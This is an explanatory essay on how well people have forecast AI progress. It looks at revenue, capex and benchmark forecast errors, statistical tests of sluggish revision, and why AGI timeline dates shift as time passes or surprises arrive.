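Anthropic underestimated its revenue even a few weeks ahead. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) reports that at about the start of June, the company was telling investors its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) gives the reported outcome as $65 billion. Anthropic's reported projection for booked revenue in the second quarter was closer, at $10.9 billion, or 6% below the actual $11.6 billion. Booked revenue is easier to forecast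 once a quarter is under way, because part of it has already come in.

### Errors in the other direction

In late 2026 OpenAI began to fall short of its own forecasts. Its annualised revenue hardly changed in October and November, and one of the Journal's unnamed sources said November's figure was nearly 20% below the company's outlook for the quarter. They largely blamed GPT-6.2's poor reception. If the outlook was for the end of December, OpenAI still had a month to close some of the gap.

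Reports of current revenue can be as far off as forecasts. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that unnamed sources put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. That was about 40% above the figure OpenAI's finance chief later gave for the end of that month, though the sources may have been using a different definition. Unnamed sources are sometimes right about details. In May, Willison (2026) quoted a Reuters Breakingviews article that cited an unnamed source for Anthropic's run-rate formula, and the prospectus later confirmed the formula.

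OpenAI also overestimated user growth, and ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users months later than planned. By November 2026 it had about 1.2 billion, judging by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which reports that roughly 100 million paying customers made up 8.5% of the weekly total. User numbers are a poor guide to revenue because OpenAI now gets most of its revenue from business customers.

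Data centres can also take longer to build than planned. Microsoft's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was $45.2 billion, below its own forecast of $50 billion and the consensus of $50.7 billion. Microsoft said that outside suppliers had delivered some computing capacity late, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Alphabet's $51.4 billion was also below the consensus of $55.1 billion. These shortfalls are weak evidence about demand. Early in the year, Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders it couldn't fill for lack of power, according to Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* (2026). Microsoft expects some of the delayed capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027, so the delay moves spending to a later quarter.

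### Did revisions catch up?

Forecasters probably corrected the survey's error for 2025 revenue. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) put the survey's question to the platform's users and shows an estimate of $29.9 billion from 13 forecasters, within 2% of the outcome. The estimate is undated, and the question stayed open until 31 December 2025, so the forecasters may have corrected the error only when the outcome was nearly known.

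Capex analysts had new figures every quarter, but their revisions lagged behind the spending. I/O Fund, an investment research site, traces the estimates for 2025 from $253 billion in September 2024 to $280 billion in early 2025 and $308 billion to $325 billion by the middle of the year. Actual spending was $410 billion, so the mid-year estimates were 21% to 25% too low. The consensus for 2026 rose at every date in the table above. Such revisions reduce the error in the long run, but an investor who relied on the December consensus would have greatly underestimated spending over the next 12 months.

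Analysts may also be underestimating capex for later years. iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* reports that they have raised their estimate of Alphabet's 2027 capex from $82 billion to $301 billion. Vanguard's consensus figures for the hyperscalers rise to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030, so analysts again expect rapid growth to end soon. Goldman Sachs thinks their 2027 forecast is probably too low.

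However, a slowdown is more plausible now than in 2024. Fitzgerald calculates that free cash flow (the cash left after capex) at the four largest spenders fell by 70% in a year and was negative for three of them in the third quarter. Goldman Sachs tracks indicators that could give early warning of a slowdown, such as imports of chip-making equipment and rental prices for AI chips, and in August all were near the top of their range since 2022. These indicators have hardly been tested, because hyperscaler capex has fallen only once in that time, by about 3% in 2023.

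## Why errors persist and how long-range dates are revised

Analysts raised their consensus forecast of 2026 capital spending five times between October 2025 and August 2026. A forecaster who expects to raise her estimate next month already has a reason to raise it today. One or two increases would mean little, but a run of five suggests that the analysts should have raised their forecast further at the start.

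### Testing forecasts by their revisions

If a forecaster uses all the available information, nobody can predict her revisions. Suppose she gives an event a 30% chance but thinks next month's news is equally likely to raise her estimate to 35% or 45%. The average is 40%, so she should say 40% now. Later news can still change her estimate, but she shouldn't be able to predict the direction. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

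The capex consensus does badly on a crude version of this test. If rises and falls were equally likely, all five revisions would go in the same direction by chance one time in 16. The estimates for 2025 also rose twice, and the outcome was higher still, which makes eight moves in the same direction. The chance of that is one in 128. These odds are rough because the estimates come from different sources and cover slightly different companies.

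Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, developed a better test, which also measures how slowly forecasters react. They estimate

outcome − forecast = β × (forecast − previous forecast) + noise,

where both forecasts are averages across forecasters and refer to the same date. If forecasters react fully to news, β is zero. A positive β means that after they raise their average forecast, it tends to be still too low. A negative β would mean that they overreact.

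The size of β depends on the weight λ that the average forecast still gives to its previous value:

β = λ/(1 − λ).

For example, suppose a panel expects a benchmark score of 40%, and then news justifies a forecast of 60%. If λ is 0.5, the average forecast rises only to 50%. It has risen by 10 points and is still 10 points too low, so β is 1. At the next survey the forecast rises to 55%, and both the revision and the remaining error are 5 points.

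Two kinds of behaviour give the same equation. Forecasters may update only occasionally because following the news takes time, in which case λ is the share who haven't updated since the last survey. Or they may all update, but only partially, which is sensible because their information is noisy.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a positive β in American inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010. It implied either that forecasters updated every six to seven months on average or that they gave new information less than half the weight it deserved. With quarterly surveys, this corresponds to a β of 1 to 1.3, so when forecasters raised their average forecast by half a point, it was typically still too low by at least another half point. Academics, banks and other businesses showed similar patterns, which makes it less likely that forecasters were just protecting their reputations.

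The delay also depended on events. It shrank after several quarters of recession, was small after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and grew during the calm decades after the mid-1980s. If AI forecasters behave the same way, they should react quickly to a dramatic release and slowly to a steady trend somewhat faster than they expected.

### Averages that move too slowly

Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test needs outcomes, so it can't be used on AGI forecasts. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, used an older test by the economist William Nordhaus that compares each revision with the one before it. The slope equals λ and should be zero for efficient forecasts. Researchers can estimate it long before the forecast date.

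Dovern and colleagues applied it to 188,639 forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries. For average forecasts made close to the end of the target year, the slope was 0.37 in advanced economies and 0.41 in emerging ones. Individual forecasters revised often, and their forecasts were less sluggish than the average.

An average forecast can respond slowly to news even if every forecaster is reasonable. Each forecaster sees slightly different evidence and revises only part of the way toward what it suggests, because it might be misleading. Pooling the forecasts cancels much of the noise in that evidence but doesn't make up for the partial revisions. The median forecast of an AI panel could therefore lag behind the news even if no panellist is stubborn.

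A reader of such a panel could try to correct for this. If λ is 0.4, β is 0.67, so after the average forecast rises by 10 points, the reader would add about 7 more. This works only if the past relationship continues, and *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* describes a working paper that concludes that professional forecasters' errors don't follow a constant pattern. Economists also disagree about how individual forecasters respond to new information. Fuhrer found that individual respondents to three large economic surveys significantly underreacted to it, so averaging may not fully explain the underreaction in the average forecast.

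Hardly any AI series is long enough for either test. A researcher needs about 25 revisions, or more than six years of quarterly forecasts, for a λ of 0.4 to be twice its standard error. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel began in June 2025. Its many questions and hundreds of members help less than they seem to, because the same few model releases affect most of the answers.

### Explanations for forecasts that were too low

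Without enough data for a formal test, the next best check is whether each proposed explanation fits the pattern of errors.

**Expecting a return to the older trend.** In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd writes that his forecasts were often halfway between the older trend and the faster one. That was reasonable at the time. The task horizon grows 8-fold in a year if it doubles every four months and 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven. A forecast halfway between these on a log scale, 5.1-fold, is wrong by a factor of about 1.6 whichever trend continues, so one year of such errors is weak evidence of bias.

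The explanation reflects worse on forecasters if they stay halfway between the old trend and the new one, or closer to the old one, as evidence accumulates. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still forecast growth that implied a seven-month doubling time. Capex analysts made the same mistake in both 2025 and 2026. Todd says he had corrected it by the end of 2025, and his later task-horizon forecast does look better than the panel's.

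Todd also admits to extrapolating bounded scores linearly, which treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%. On the logit scale, it is much closer to a rise from 10% to 20%. This mistake makes forecasts too low for benchmarks with scores near zero and too high for those near the maximum.

AI Digest's survey for 2025 only partly fits that pattern. Respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified, which started at 72%, but their forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. Their largest error was on Cybench, which started at 35%, although a straight line and an S-curve initially rise at similar rates from that level. Epoch AI found that some respondents had argued from the benchmark's difficulty without extrapolating its trend. Mistaking an S-curve for a straight line also can't explain errors about revenue or the task horizon, because neither has a ceiling at 100%.

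An out-of-date baseline makes a forecast wrong by the same factor at every horizon, so it can explain much of a short-range error but not an error that grows with time. It also can't explain all of the error in AI Digest's revenue forecast for 2025. Respondents mentioned growth rates up to about threefold, and Epoch AI calculated that threefold growth from the correct baseline would have given $19.2 billion, well below the actual $30.4 billion.

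A further part of that error may come from adding the companies together before extrapolating. The growth rate of a total rises as its fastest-growing part makes up more of it, even if no company speeds up. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion, and Anthropic's was $0.9 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. Applying threefold growth to OpenAI and tenfold growth to Anthropic gives $25.5 billion, which closes more than half of the gap between $19.2 billion and the outcome.

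Anyone outside the AI companies has an outdated baseline for capabilities, because the companies use models internally before releasing them. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speedup in progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

**Slow revision.** On 5 November 2026, METR published its estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from this that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, which were more aggressive than those of its other authors. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3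 times for the year.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, argues that forecasters who changed their minds in November were correcting a failure to do so earlier. Anthropic had been saying that AI was speeding up its research, and about six weeks before METR's report it had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. A forecaster who believed that figure should have moved then. But she also had reason to discount a company's claims about itself, and an outside assessment was new information.

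People can also overreact to the report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but most readers had to trust the researchers' judgement because of the company's redactions. thezvi thinks the revisions were in the right direction but worries that some people went too far.

Of the four explanations, expecting the older trend to return explains the most errors, including those about the task horizon and capital spending. Old baselines made several short-range errors worse. The straight-line mistake probably matters for only a few benchmarks. Slow revision fits the consensus capex forecasts well, but some individual AI forecasters have revised quickly, such as Cotra, who raised her task-horizon forecast from 24 hours to over 100 after a single model.

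### The case against a general bias

Most of the low forecasts since 2024 have one main cause, which is that AI progress sped up and stayed fast. If ten errors each have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they contain about as much information as

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8

independent errors. A list of ten benchmarks on which forecasters were too low is therefore fairly weak evidence that they will be too low in the next decade.

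The choice of questions also contributes to forecasting errors. People tend to write questions about benchmarks on which they expect progress, and few choose ones that top models have already saturated or that nobody is trying to improve on. Afterwards, people remember the benchmarks that moved most. A careful forecaster can adjust for this by considering which questions were asked, but one who relies on the average pace of older benchmarks will underestimate progress.

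Prieto found no general bias in the Metaculus tournament or in 34 resolved questions from an earlier Metaculus series, asked in late 2019 and early 2020. Most of the forecasts in his main study came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they can't show whether a bias has developed since.

Forecasters have also expected too much in some areas. AI Digest's respondents expected far more public concern about technology than there was. The AI Futures Project says its biggest error was in predicting public attention, although it wonders whether it chose a bad measure. In AI 2027, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened. Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks have greatly overestimated the length of tasks AI can do reliably inside real companies.

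These errors suggest that people who follow AI closely have underestimated benchmark scores and revenue but overestimated how strongly the public and governments would respond. A forecaster who corrected for a general tendency to underestimate AI would therefore improve her forecasts of scores and revenue but worsen her forecasts of public and government responses.

### Company leaders' predictions

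Leaders of AI companies see unreleased models, so their forecasts start from more recent information than anyone else's. They also benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. According to Todd, their predicted dates have been slightly too early.

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is among the most ambitious. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but puts the chance of it coming true at about 6%. The post also criticizes the company for making no intermediate predictions that anyone could check. Even after their large revision in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave only a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, a later deadline than Anthropic's.

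Whether a prediction counts as correct can depend on how it is worded. If an executive predicts that AI will soon write 90% of code, she could mean the code at her own company or all the code in the world. Suppose AI writes 90% of the code at her company and at others that together produce a third of the world's code, and none elsewhere. Her prediction is then right for her company, but AI writes only 30% of the world's code. It also matters whether she counts every line a model produces or only the lines that engineers keep.

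Bold predictions are occasionally right. According to Todd, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict AI's recent advances in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called pure fantasy. But one success picked out afterwards is little evidence of how often such forecasts succeed.

The AI Futures Project gives some weight to company researchers who expect AI to automate AI research soon. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) argues that if nobody at these companies expected full automation of coding by 2029, that would be good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count in favour, though only slightly. For example, if some researchers were certain to hold that view when automation is near, and 90% likely to hold it when it isn't, hearing it should raise a 50% estimate only to about 53%.

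### Why dates move later while nothing happens

Long-range dates can move in one direction even when forecasters are unbiased. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening each month, and the median forecast is that it will take five years. If it hasn't happened a month later, the median forecast is still five years from then, so the median date moves one month later for every month that passes without the event, even if there is no bad news.

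This is compatible with efficient revision, because the expected change in the forecaster's probability is still zero. In this example, the chance of the event in the first month is about 1.1%. If it happens that month, the probability of it occurring within the original five years rises from 50% to 100%. If it doesn't, that probability falls to 49.4%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still exactly 50%. But anyone looking at past forecasts of AGI sees only the small falls, since AGI hasn't arrived.

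For a general formula, let *h*(*t*) be the chance per month that the event happens at time *t*, given that it hasn't happened before. At time *s* the median *M* is the date by which the chance that the event still hasn't happened is half of what it is at *s*. If nothing else changes, the median moves later at a rate of

*h*(*s*)/*h*(*M*)

months per month. If the forecaster expects the monthly chance to rise, as most people do when they think AI is improving quickly, the median moves by less than a month per month. It moves faster only if she expects the chance to be lower at the median date than it is now.

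The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of "weakly general AI" moved about 16 months later in a recent 11-month period. If forecasters thought the event had the same chance of happening each month, 11 months passing without it would move the median 11 months later. Waiting could explain all 16 months only if they thought the event was about 1.5 times as likely in a month now as in a month around the median date. Otherwise, the other five months must come from disappointing news, a change in how people read the question or a change in who was forecasting.

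Waiting can move some forecasts much further than that. In August 2026 Eli Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. If it hasn't arrived by January 2030, and he has learned nothing else, only the later half of his distribution remains. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant from then on, his 90% date implies a new median around 2047. The median would be earlier if he thinks the early 2030s are the likeliest part of the remaining period. Either way, his median could move from about three years away to a decade or more away simply because the likeliest years had passed.

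### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Many experts' dates for AGI moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Lifland's median date for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. This four-year delay is far more than the passing of seven months can easily explain, and much of it came from corrections and changes to his group's model.

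AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Its main authors then brought their median dates for the automated coder forward twice.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

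Both authors moved their dates earlier in both revisions, as we would expect if they were revising slowly. But two revisions are far too few for Nordhaus's test, and the larger change a few months before had moved the dates later. For the August forecasts, the authors also used new methods based on coding uplift and revenue, and now explicitly assumed that AI development would go as fast as technically possible. Some of them had already assumed this, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from new evidence about AI.

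In November the group forecast when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This is a harder milestone than the automated coder, so the new dates don't belong in the same table. Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Everyone in the group now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027.

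The December 2025 delay and the November 2026 reversal both concern how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. The model's dates had moved later largely because its authors became less optimistic about this speedup. METR's report suggests that AI was already speeding up research more than the new model allowed for. If METR is right, the authors overcorrected rather than reacted too slowly.

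Lifland and colleagues got new dates by keeping only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the date later, because it implied slower growth between the two months. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

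The February date deserves caution. Fewer than 4% of the futures in Kokotajlo's version of the model had a speed-up that large, so the result depends on combinations of assumptions he had considered unlikely. METR's range for the overall speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, is also consistent with a much smaller effect of AI. If METR had a 50% chance of reporting about 2 times when AI's true contribution was at least 1.7, and a 10% chance when it was lower, its report should raise the probability of a contribution that large from 4% to 17%. The forecasters consider it more likely than that, partly because they had other evidence and partly because they concluded that their model was wrong. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

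### What a surprise should change

How far a near-term surprise should move a long-range date depends on what the forecaster is unsure about. In a simple model,

waiting time = doublings still needed × doubling time.

Kokotajlo changed both numbers in April 2026. He cut his estimate of the task horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. METR's longest published 80% horizon was then 1.5 hours. With a constant doubling time, the waits are:

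| Horizon needed | Doublings | Wait at 5.5 months | Wait at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 12.0 | 66 months | 48 months |
| One working year | 10.4 | 57 months | 42 months |

The faster doubling time alone brings the date forward by 18 months, and the lower threshold alone by 9. His actual model gives even earlier dates because it allows for faster-than-exponential growth.

A change in the pace of AI progress shifts distant dates more than near ones. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that with a doubling time of 170 days, AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in four years. With a doubling time of four months, it would take a little under three years. For a milestone twice as many doublings away, the same change would bring the date forward by more than two years.

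In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers seem to have revised how fast they expect AI to progress more than how advanced they think it already is. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the median date for machines that do every task better than people moved from 2047 to 2042, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2116 to 2098. The waits shrank by similar proportions, from 24 to 18 years and from 93 to 74. If researchers had only decided that AI was a few years further along than they had thought, both dates should have moved by about the same number of years. However, each survey had different respondents, whose views may have differed from the start.

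Forecasters who are unsure how much capability AGI requires should revise their dates much less after a jump in capability. For example, a forecaster might expect capability to double every four months, with a median estimate that AGI needs ten more doublings, or 40 months. Five doublings then happen at once, AGI doesn't arrive, and capability goes back to doubling every four months.

| What she believes about the threshold | Median wait before | Median wait after |
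|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 10 doublings away | 40 months | 20 months |
| It is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 doublings away | 40 months | 30 months |
| Every doubling has the same chance of reaching it | 40 months | 40 months |

In the middle row, the jump brings AI closer to every remaining threshold but also rules out the lowest ones, and the second effect cancels half of the first. In the last row, the second effect cancels the first completely, because learning that five doublings weren't enough for AGI doesn't change her estimate of how many more it needs. If she instead learned that horizons would now double every two months, the wait would be half as long in all three rows.

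People who expect AGI at very different dates can therefore agree about next year's benchmark scores. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree less about how quickly benchmark scores will rise than about how much those scores show about progress towards AGI. If a benchmark saturates years earlier than expected, Erdil can leave his date almost unchanged without contradicting himself. Evidence that AI was rapidly speeding up research outside well-defined tests would be harder for him to dismiss, because it concerns the speed of progress and comes closer to the abilities he thinks benchmarks miss.
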